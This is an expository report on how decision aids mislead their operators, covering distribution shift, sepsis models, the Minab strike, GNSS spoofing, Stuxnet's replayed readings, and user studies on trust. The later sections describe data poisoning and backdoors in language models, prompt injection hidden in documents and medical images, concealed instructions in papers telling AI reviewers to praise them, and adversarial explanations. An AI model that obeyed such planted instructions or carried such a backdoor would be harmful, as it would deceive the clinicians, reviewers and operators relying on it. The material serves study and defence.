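| Situation | "Friend" | "Unknown" | Hostile among the unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57 | 43 | 40 (93%) |
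| 60 allies arrive without transponders | 57 | 103 | 40 (39%) |
| 60 allies arrive with transponders | 114 | 46 | 40 (87%) |
| 60 enemies arrive | 57 | 103 | 100 (97%) |

The missing transponders account for most of the drop, since the same number of allies with transponders would have lowered the figure only to 87 percent. The operator can't see from her screen whether the newcomers are allies or enemies, so someone has to tell her. The screen shows 57 friends and 103 unknowns either way, but an unknown vehicle is probably friendly if the newcomers are allies and almost certainly hostile if they are enemies.

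The allies' arrival greatly raises the threshold β, which is how strongly her own evidence must favour a threat before she acts. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β after an "unknown" result is initially 3/40, or 0.075, so she should fire unless her own evidence points strongly the other way. Once the allies arrive, β is 63/40, or about 1.6, so she needs evidence 21 times as strong. If she considers killing an ally worse than letting an enemy go, she needs even stronger evidence.

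Whether the aid has failed here is debatable. "Unknown" still correctly describes a vehicle that did not reply, and "friend" is as reliable as before. But the operator's habit of reading "unknown" as "enemy", which served her well until the allies came, is now wrong. Calling this an operator error would miss the cause, because she could be following a rule that was right 93 percent of the time the day before.

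### People and models that meet unfamiliar cases

In the combat example, the aid treated each type of vehicle as it always had, but distribution shift can also change how accurate an aid is on individual cases. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied reliance under covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the cases change but the relation between a case and its right answer does not. Suppose developers train a model only on defendants over 25 and a court uses it for a 19-year-old. The model applies the pattern it found among older people, which may not hold for the younger defendant. The software still runs the same calculation, and its answer looks the same as its other answers.

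Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested what people do in this situation. They used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography. They trained the models for the first two tasks only on defendants above about 25, and the model for the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters. For each task, 1,296 participants recruited online judged ten cases like the model's training data and ten unlike it (younger defendants or shorter biographies). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the models and for participants who had no help.

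| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On unfamiliar defendants, both models' accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. If people could sense this, they should have followed the models less. At first sight they did, since their answers matched the model's about 10 percentage points less often for young defendants than for older ones. In the profession task, the difference was tiny and in the opposite direction.

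But agreement with the model does not always show reliance on it. Only half of the participants saw the model's prediction for each case. In the pretrial task, agreement also fell among people who had never seen any prediction, so they could not have been relying on the model less. Their own judgement differed from the model's more often for young defendants. In the reoffending task, agreement did not fall significantly in two of the three groups that saw the predictions. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people noticed the model was unsuited to these cases.

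The study by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence that advice leads people to repeat its errors. On unfamiliar cases in the pretrial and profession tasks, people who saw the model's predictions generally gave the same wrong answers as the model more often than people who did not. Some participants could also change a defendant's details, such as his age, and see how the prediction changed. This did not make them better at rejecting wrong predictions, although in the two defendant tasks they found the help more useful.

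No group performed significantly better than the model alone, even on the unfamiliar cases. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a person will catch a model's mistakes when circumstances change. However, the participants were not judges and had seen at most six training examples. An experienced judge might know things about young defendants that the model had no chance to learn.

Liu and colleagues think people in the profession task may have relied on the model when a biography was too short for them to feel sure, although people without help were more accurate on the short ones. This suggests that the conditions that weaken a model can also weaken the operator's confidence in her own judgement, and lead her to rely on it most when it is least reliable.

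An aid could warn the operator that a case is unfamiliar. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how far a case lay from a model's training data and turned the result into a confidence score. In their user study, the score helped people to trust high-scoring results and disregard the rest. Such a score can help only if it detects that a case differs from the training data, and an operator who disregards a result still has to decide the case some other way.

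### Sepsis alerts and other hospital models

Hospitals use learned models to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change over the years, so a model can become outdated without any single event causing it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measures this effect for a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. In its example of 100 patients, 11 develop sepsis, and the model gives an alert for any patient whose estimated risk is above 10 percent. Compared with its original performance, the model would miss one more of the 11 and give seven more false alarms among the other 89.

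Those changes are about 9 percentage points in the miss rate and 8 in the false-alarm rate. A clinician would probably not notice them, since they build up over years and a few extra false alarms could easily be due to chance. A missed case is also hard to trace to the model, because the patient may seem to have deteriorated without warning.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospitals within weeks. Severe COVID-19 can cause fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests, which are also signs of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts before and during the pandemic in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. A rise in alerts could mean that more patients are dangerously ill or only that more of them resemble sepsis patients. A nurse who gets more alerts than usual can't tell which without examining the patients, and she has less time to do that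 in a pandemic.

A sudden shift may also be temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict deaths around the time of surgery. In the first wave, the hospital did fewer planned operations, its patients were sicker and a larger share of its work was urgent. After the second wave, all three had almost returned to normal, but staff continued to record patients' physical condition more fully than before. A model retrained on first-wave patients might therefore have been poorly suited to patients both before the first wave and after the second.

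The same paper describes a study by Duckworth and colleagues of a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. After the pandemic began, the model scored lower on a standard measure of how well it ranked patients who needed admission above those who did not. Admissions had also shifted, and the model scored higher on another standard measure of accuracy that depends partly on how common admission is. A hospital that tracked only the second measure might have concluded that the model was improving.

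Some shifts come from changes that no clinician would consider a fault. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a system for monitoring the data that reach clinical models. The system detected no shift when two hospitals replaced a common heart test with a more sensitive version, but it did detect shifts at another hospital after the number of orders for two other blood tests changed. Models also transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the other way round. These hospital studies concern models and their data more than clinicians, so they show how an aid's reliability can change but not whether its operators adjust.

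### Out-of-date data and the strike on Minab

An aid can also be wrong because the world has changed since someone last updated its data. On 28 February 2026, an air strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 123 children, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting (Калинин, 2026, *Провал разведки и технологий*). US forces had used old data, satellite images and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining battlefield intelligence.

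*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays US press accounts of what Pentagon investigators found about the US strike on an Iranian primary school. Years earlier, US intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven. According to US officials, some had expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information about possible targets.

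Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). A company spokesperson also said that Palantir was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Even if both statements are true, the output could still have been disastrous, because software can work correctly on outdated data.

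This makes Minab a borderline case. If the aid is the Maven software alone, the cause resembles an environmental disturbance, since the building's use changed and an intact program received an outdated description. If the aid includes the databases that supply it, the missing link between them looks more like a malfunction. The second reading seems better, because the US military already had the correct information but it did not reach the people choosing targets. The distinction may have made little difference to the operator. Staff who believed that Maven checked the age of its data had reason to be reassured when no flag appeared, but if the system made no such check, a missing flag was no evidence that the data was current.

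This account rests largely on unnamed officials. The military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays CNN's reporting that the Pentagon delayed a review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Until it releases them, outsiders cannot tell whether the operators could see how old the record was.

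## How does an attacker make an aid mislead its operator?

An attacker could also cause an error like the one in the Minab records. Stored data is one of four places where an attacker can interfere with a decision aid. The others are the signals the aid senses, its program and settings, and the display or explanation the operator reads.

| Where the attacker interferes | Example | What the operator sees |
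|---|---|---|
| Signals the aid senses | False satellite signals reach a ship's receiver | A normal chart with the ship in the wrong place |
| Data it learned from or looks up | False articles enter a medical model's training text | Good answers to most questions and a confident wrong answer to a few |
| The aid itself | An intruder raises the level at which an alarm sounds | Silence, as on an uneventful day |
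| The display or explanation | Old readings replace current ones | Steady, healthy-looking numbers |

### Timing and concealment

An attacker can choose when and in which case the aid goes wrong, as with the false database entry on a pilot's route, and can hide the signs that would reveal the failure.

An attacker can do more harm than random faults at the same error rate by choosing when the errors occur. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 readings on a voyage, and an error in any of 10 decisive readings could put the ship aground. If the aid is wrong at random 1 percent of the time, it makes 10 errors per voyage, but on average only 0.1 of them falls on a decisive reading. An attacker who can cause 10 errors will put all of them on the decisive readings. The aid's error rate is still 1 percent, but the ship gets 100 times as many decisive errors.

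Attackers can conceal their interference because they can look for telltale signs in advance. Accidental failures tend to leave such signs. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver showed the letters "DR", and the icing that the BEA describes would show up as an absurd tailwind. An attacker who knows the system well can keep these signs off the screen, but many attackers lack that knowledge or don't bother. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites a report by the maritime analysis firm Windward of ships whose positions jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres. A false position only a few hundred metres from the true one is much more dangerous, because a navigator would not steer by one that is obviously wrong.

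### How jamming and spoofing work

An attacker can mislead an aid without breaking into it, by managing what its sensors perceive. Llinas and colleagues use the US Air Force's term "indirect" information warfare for doing this to an enemy's surveillance sensors. Interference with satellite navigation also requires no break-in, because the attacker only has to transmit signals.

A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the exact time. For satellite i, the distance that the receiver measures is

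ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

Here sᵢ is the position of satellite i, x is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The receiver's position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second. Timing errors of about three millionths of a second can therefore move a ship's marker half a mile on the chart, like the one the officer saw jump onto land.

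Jamming drowns out these weak signals with radio noise, so the receiver can't measure the times at all. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver calculates a false position even though it is working correctly. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that crews usually notice jamming at once. Spoofing is harder to detect and sometimes sets off no cockpit warning, so IATA considers it the greater safety risk.

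The false position can also spread to other systems, because aircraft use satellite positions and time for navigation displays, terrain warnings, data links with controllers and the position reports they broadcast to other traffic. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists clock shifts and abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed among the symptoms of spoofing. Icing can cause the same mismatch by making the airspeed reading false, whereas spoofing falsifies the ground speed.

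The US Army seems to have treated jamming as safer than spoofing. Some tests near its White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve spoofing. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft.

Losing the signal can still be dangerous. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes an air ambulance flight to collect a patient in New Mexico just after midnight on 14 May 2026. The crew's briefing included a military notice of jamming in the area. The pilots told the controller that they had lost GPS, and he gave them headings to fly while his supervisor asked the military to stop jamming. When the crew reported that they could see the town of Ruidoso, the controller cleared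 them for a visual approach, and the supervisor told the military that it could resume. About five minutes later, on a night with no moon, the aircraft hit a mountain between it and the airport, killing all four people on board.

The laboratory describes jamming as a factor in the crash, but the NTSB has not named a cause. The jamming was deliberate, but nobody was trying to mislead this crew, so for them it was an environmental disturbance.

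### How common the interference is

IATA's best figures come from data that aircraft record automatically, not from pilots' reports. GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, then hardly changed in 2025, when the provisional figure was 57.1. Some of these losses may have had natural causes, such as solar storms. The count can also miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still have a strong signal. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

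Reports suggest that spoofing has grown faster than jamming. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) gives increases since 2023 of 67 percent for jamming and 193 percent for spoofing. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The summary also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000.

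That multiplier is uncertain, but reports clearly capture only a small share of events. ICAO's *GNSS Vulnerabilities Threats* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the UN's civil aviation body, gives a pilot reporting ratio of between 2.6 and 8.1 percent. If this is the share of detected events that pilots report, the true number is between 12 and 38 times the reported one. Pilots may notice interference without reporting it. EASA guidance now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, though it still calls for a report of every spoofing event. The number of jamming reports could therefore fall even if jamming continues at the same rate.

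EASA also looks for interference in the positions that aircraft broadcast. It treats poor position quality in many aircraft at once as a sign of jamming, and an impossible speed between two reported positions as a sign of spoofing. In the week to 25 November 2026, it listed 43 affected regions of airspace, from Warsaw to Yangon, and marked six of them for spoofing. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reports a disruption outside these regions on 9 November. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) finds that attacks on aviation communications have delayed flights, and that the Federal Aviation Administration has more work to do to prevent them.

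Some receivers do not recover when the false signal ends. ICAO's slides include an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that met spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 percent broadcast good position quality again once they had left the affected area, but about 10 percent were still broadcasting the worst possible value when they reached the ocean, a continent away from the attacker. A pilot who looked only at the receiver's current state would have reason to think it was broken.

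At sea, recent reports of interference follow the fighting around Iran. UKMTO (2025), the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, recorded a marked rise in interference reports from the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Arabian Gulf in October 2025. It could not tell whether interference had increased or crews had become better at reporting it. After war broke out on 28 February 2026, false positions also misled people watching ships from a distance. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes tracking displays that showed ships sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not.

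In early May, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advice to shipping, described interference around the strait as sporadic and below its March level. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) still put August reports below the March peak, but traffic through the strait was then about 90 percent below normal, and ships that stay away send no reports. By 12 November, according to a later JMIC advisory, interference persisted in the strait and had increased in the Arabian Gulf. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) puts the number of ships affected at up to 1,000 a day. Most must have been at anchor or elsewhere in the region, since only a few dozen a day were passing through the strait. Shipping companies have responded by retraining crews in traditional navigation.

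It is harder to show that spoofing caused a particular accident. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and several commercial analysts concluded that false satellite signals had probably misled its navigators. According to Inside GNSS, the ship's operator has not publicly confirmed their conclusion.

### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

The officer on a spoofed ship can still check the aid against her radar. An attacker who controls the display can remove that kind of check, at least for an operator who sees the machinery only through a screen. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where fast-spinning centrifuges separate uranium gas.

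Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial security, reconstructed two forms of the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). In the earlier one, the software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges. Operators in the control room saw the normal readings, and the plant's alarm programs received them too, so they did not trigger an alarm.

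The later form ran the rotors too fast for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Each time, it suspended the plant's own control program. That program supplied the speeds for the display, so the display kept showing the last normal speed.

If an attacker uses replay to keep an aid silent whether or not there is a threat, its silence is no longer evidence of safety. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the operator's threshold β should then fall from 81 to 9, its value with no aid. An operator who doesn't know about the attack will still use a threshold of 81, so she may dismiss evidence that should have persuaded her, such as a strange noise or a colleague's worry.

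Langner argued that the attackers could have broken many centrifuges at once but preferred to wear them out gradually, so that engineers would look for faults in the plant rather than an attack. The attack also hid the symptoms, but imperfectly, because staff near the machines could have heard them slow down. The false readings repeated exactly every 21 seconds, which real sensor noise never does. A program could check for that, but a person watching steady gauges would probably not notice.

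### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

An attacker can interfere with an AI aid before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or specially designed examples in the material from which a model learns. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this on language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. They replaced as little as 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

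The corrupted models also scored as well as clean models on the standard medical tests. The tests did not cover what had gone wrong, just as an intact sensor's self-test does not cover the ice cloud around it. A clinician would see an aid that scores well and gives sound advice on most subjects. The researchers caught about 92 percent of the harmful content by comparing the models' statements with a database of known medical relationships. That check depends on the database being correct, and an attacker might target the database next.

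Poisoning can also let the attacker choose when the aid fails. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned examples, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had learned from far more clean text. Their trigger made the models produce gibberish, which any operator would notice. A backdoor that produced a believable wrong answer would be more useful to an attacker, but the experiment does not show how many documents that would take.

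Attackers who cannot reach the training data may still be able to reach a document that the aid will read. A language model receives both the operator's request and the document as text and does not reliably distinguish between them, so it may follow an instruction contained in the document. That instruction can be too small or faint for a person to see. If it tells the model to leave out the most important finding and the model complies, the operator sees an ordinary page and a fluent summary that omits the finding.

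Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attacks on four commercial models that could read both images and text, and found all four vulnerable. Medical images containing instructions that a human observer would not easily see could make a model give harmful output. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, not whether a doctor would have believed it.

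Researchers have already used hidden instructions to target peer reviewers who let an AI read papers for them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers, by authors from 14 institutions, that contained concealed instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Some of the text was white on a white page. One professor defended the trick as a way to catch these reviewers, but an instruction to praise a paper would also benefit its authors if nobody discovered it.

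### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An attacker may be able to mislead an operator without changing the AI's answer. Models are sometimes wrong on their own, and many explain their answers, so someone who controls the explanation can wait for a mistake and make it convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan call this an adversarial explanation attack in *When AI Persuades* (2026). In their scenario, the question and answer stay the same, and the attacker changes only how the explanation argues for the answer, for example by tampering with the software that carries text from the model to the screen.

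They tested the idea on 205 people, recruited at a US university and through an online labour market. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, each with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. The researchers had a language model write the explanations, varying the style of reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone and the visual presentation. They then used other models to discard explanations that did not fit the intended style or seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

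The measure of misplaced trust is a simple difference, which Fan and colleagues call the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign explanation

In the experiment, the adversarial explanations always supported wrong answers and the benign ones always supported right answers. A person who could tell them apart perfectly might rate their trust at 1 for the wrong answers and 7 for the right ones, the ends of the scale, which gives a gap of −6. A gap near zero is therefore already bad, and a positive gap means people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones.

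| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 4.38 | 4.75 | −0.37 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |

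People could tell wrong answers from right ones fairly well on easy questions but not at all on hard ones, where they would most want an aid. Their trust had poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms. The result for medicine is also worrying, though the participants were not clinicians.

Fan and colleagues emphasise the gap of −0.06 for the ratings, about 65 percent of the total, that people said they had based on the explanation. That figure probably overstates the attack's strength. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a mistake would tend to credit her own knowledge and drop out of this group. The gap of −0.37 for all questions avoids this problem and is still small on a seven-point scale.

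The comparison also can't show how much of the trust came from the manipulated wording. People might have trusted the same wrong answers just as much with a plain explanation. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare trust ratings for identical wrong answers shown with persuasive and with plain explanations.

Among the explanation styles, citing studies or statistics in a neutral tone did well, while flattery and emotional appeals mostly did worse. The most successful combination had a gap of +0.91 and the least successful −3.51. But the design allowed 126 combinations, which leaves about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each if they were spread evenly. With so many small groups, a few will look very persuasive or very unpersuasive by chance. The broad preference for citations and a neutral tone is therefore more believable than the ranking of any one combination.

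Participants' average trust fell only slightly, from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end, although three quarters of the answers were wrong throughout. After ten low ratings in a row, the next rating averaged about 2. Fan and colleagues interpret such a run as repeated detection of attacks, but they counted any rating of 1 to 3 as a detection, so the longest runs may come mainly from people who distrusted nearly everything. The experiment shows that people can trust wrong and right answers to a similar degree. It does not show how often they would have followed the wrong ones, because participants did not have to act on any answer.

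## Can an attacker gain by making operators distrust a sound aid?

In a study by Fan and colleagues, people who read persuasive explanations kept most of their trust in an AI that was wrong three times in four. Some attackers would instead want operators to stop using an aid that is nearly always right. An attacker can gain from this if people make better decisions with the aid than without it.

Suppose an analyst is right 80 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time with an aid. An attacker makes the aid give five wrong answers, but she recognises each one, so they do no direct harm. If she then ignores the aid for her next 200 decisions, she makes about 40 errors instead of 20. Had she believed all five wrong answers, they would have caused only five errors. The attacker can stop after the fifth answer, because the extra errors happen while the aid is working properly.

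This attack needs errors that the operator notices, whereas the replayed readings at Natanz worked only while nobody noticed the replay. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues argue that people base their trust in an AI mainly on its performance. An attack that produces wrong outputs therefore also makes the AI look unreliable, which leads people to refuse its later help.

### Simulated operators and early failures

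In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) looked for the moment when a few failures would do the most damage. They tested their attacks only on simulated operators, using a computer model of memory they had developed with data from 16 people.

In the task, an operator searches an overhead image for a red circle. Before each search, she chooses whether an automated aid or a human commander will give her an arrow towards it. The aid gives its arrow at once but is right on only 70 percent of trials, while the commander is always right but takes five seconds. The screen shows her the age of the aid's data, the number of sensors that detected the target, or both. The aid is wrong whenever the data are more than 24 hours old or only one sensor detected the target, so an operator who sees both figures could know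 in advance when to avoid it.

The model makes each choice from stored experience:

1. After every trial it stores what the screen showed, which source it chose, whether the arrow was right and how long the search took.
2. On a new trial it gives each memory a weight, which is higher if the experience was recent, happened often or resembles the present situation.
3. It uses these weights to average the remembered search times for each source.
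4. It picks the source with the shorter predicted time. It then predicts in the same way whether the aid will be right, and follows the aid's arrow only if the prediction is favourable.

Before adjusting for resemblance, the model sets the strength of a memory to ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5) plus random noise, where tⱼ is the time since the jth occurrence of the experience. An occurrence four times as old as another therefore adds half as much to the sum.

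The model starts with three practice memories: a 3-second search when the aid is right, a 15-second search when it is wrong and an 8-second search with the commander. If failures carry 30 percent of the weight, the predicted time with the aid is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 15, or 6.6 seconds, and the model chooses the aid. If recent failures raise their weight to 50 percent, the predicted time rises to 9 seconds and the model chooses the commander. It then gains no new memories of the aid, so it cannot learn that the aid has recovered until noise or a favourable reading leads it to try the aid again.

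Lebiere and colleagues made the aid fail on 10 percent of the trials on which it would otherwise have been right. When they spread these failures at random, the aid's overall reliability fell from 70 to about 63 percent. They also concentrated the same expected number of failures in the first or middle third of the trials. In another version they made the aid more reliable than usual at the start, and in a final one they made the commander less reliable. The table shows the percentage of trials on which the simulated operators chose the commander.

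| Disruption | Only age shown | Only number of sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 32 | 19 |
| Aid fails at random times | 40 | 40 | 27 |
| Aid fails early | 49 | 49 | 34 |
| Aid unusually good early | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Commander fails early | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones, so concentrating the failures was not enough to increase the damage. Early failures did more damage because the simulated operators had few memories of the aid working well to offset them. Lebiere and colleagues did not test failures concentrated at the end.

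Some of this avoidance was sensible, because the aid was right only about 49 percent of the time during the early attack. Given the model's starting search times, that made it slower on average than the commander. The percentages cover the whole session, so they combine reasonable caution during the attack with distrust that lingered afterward. But the aid was just as bad during the middle attack, so lingering distrust likely contributed to the difference between the two attacks.

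It is less clear whether early failures lowered the model's estimates of the aid's reliability. Lebiere and colleagues write that they did, but their table shows no fall. When the screen showed only the age of the data, the average estimate was 82 percent after early failures and 77 percent without any disruption. The change in choices is therefore better established than any change in trust.

The last row of the table suggests another attack. An attacker who wants operators to rely too much on an aid can sabotage whatever they would use instead, without tampering with the aid.

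### Attacks on tasks that people find easy

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues tested the timing of attacks on people. They recruited 225 online workers in the United States to sort pictures of birds into nine kinds, with help from an AI that was 96 percent accurate. For each picture, participants made their own guess, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers attacked 5 of the first 16 pictures by adding noise that made the AI name the wrong bird. They did not attack the last 10 pictures, and the AI was right on all of them.

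For some participants, the researchers chose the five pictures at random. For the others, they chose pictures that people usually feel sure about. A participant who is certain that she is looking at a gull can tell without help that the AI is wrong. To find these pictures, the researchers had 179 other people sort the birds unaided, treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence, and trained a second model to predict it.

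Participants who had seen the AI fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often on the last ten pictures than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). Because the AI was right on all ten, every disagreement was a wrong answer, so distrust made these participants less accurate. The effect was small, with the choice of pictures explaining about 2 percent of the variation between participants.

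Two other measures were weaker still. The difference in reported trust fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). There was also no significant difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer after first choosing another, a more direct measure of reliance than reported trust. Because every participant faced five attacks, the experiment cannot show how much five visible errors reduce reliance compared with none.

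Lu and colleagues then wrote a program that decides when to attack. It estimates an operator's hidden level of trust from the advice she has accepted or rejected so far, and looks two tasks ahead. In their tests the attacker's score was

U = 0.5 × (rejections of the AI's advice) − c × (number of attacks)

Here c is the penalty to the attacker for each attack, such as the risk of exposure. If c is 0.2, an attack is worthwhile only if it causes more than 0.4 extra rejections on average. The program scored higher than simpler strategies when the penalty was moderate. It did about as well as attacking every time when the penalty was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was very high.

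These tests used only simulated people. In one set, the researchers modelled them on the participants' behaviour in the first 16 tasks. In the other, they assumed two types of people, one sceptical of AI and one willing to follow it unless it was obviously wrong. The score also counts every rejection as a gain for the attacker, even when the operator rightly rejects a false answer that the attacker has just caused. A better score would count only the correct advice that the operator later rejects.

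### False terrain warnings

Pilots have met something like this attack since satellite spoofing became common, although nobody seems to have planned it. An airliner's ground proximity warning system has a basic part, which measures height above the ground by radio, and an enhanced part, which can warn earlier because it compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a map of the terrain ahead. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, explains that spoofing does not affect the basic part but corrupts the satellite altitude on which the enhanced part relies, which can cause false warnings later in the flight.

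In *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, Tong and Churchill (2024) describe one such warning: an American Airlines captain received an alert to pull up while his Boeing 777 was at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain. IFALPA (2025), the international federation of pilots' associations, warns that a false position can also prevent a warning that the crew needs. Pilots therefore have good reason to distrust the enhanced part while its data are false.

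According to OPSGROUP, false warnings had become so routine that crews treated warnings with suspicion and reacted late. It feared crews would take genuine warnings less seriously, especially those from the basic part of the warning system, which spoofing leaves intact. Some crews also said they had missed other, valid warnings among the many that spoofing sets off.

These are reports and expert judgements, and nobody timed the pilots' reactions. In an OPSGROUP survey of 1,997 flight crew, about 70 percent rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme, but worried crews were probably more likely to answer. One air traffic control centre received 2,021 reports of satellite interference in seven months, and only 36 of those reports mentioned a terrain warning. That count may be too low, because controllers may not hear about warnings that crews ignore or that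 sound after the aircraft has left the area.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists "mistrust in flight deck systems" and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference with satellite navigation (GNSS), according to guidance quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*.

Obeying every warning is also dangerous. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that some crews responded to false warnings by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. In the cockpit, terrain warnings take priority over warnings about other aircraft, which makes a sudden climb in busy airspace riskier. EASA now provides a radio phrase, "GNSS PULL UP", for crews who have to climb because of such a warning.

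Other advice allows crews to silence the system. The newspaper Dawn quotes a manager at a European airline who asks crews to fly the emergency manoeuvre the first time the warning sounds. If the warning comes back and their analysis has found no danger, he sees no choice but to turn the system off and depend on the others. OPSGROUP recommends switching off only the enhanced part, at cruising altitude, and only if the airline has approved the procedure.

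Silencing terrain warnings has contributed to crashes. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA notice about pilots who fly low enough to set off repeated nuisance warnings and then switch the system off. The notice links this habit, combined with worsening weather in which pilots lose sight of the ground, to some accidents in which an aircraft under control flew into terrain. Those nuisance warnings did not come from spoofing, but a pilot who switches the system off because of spoofed warnings loses the same protection.

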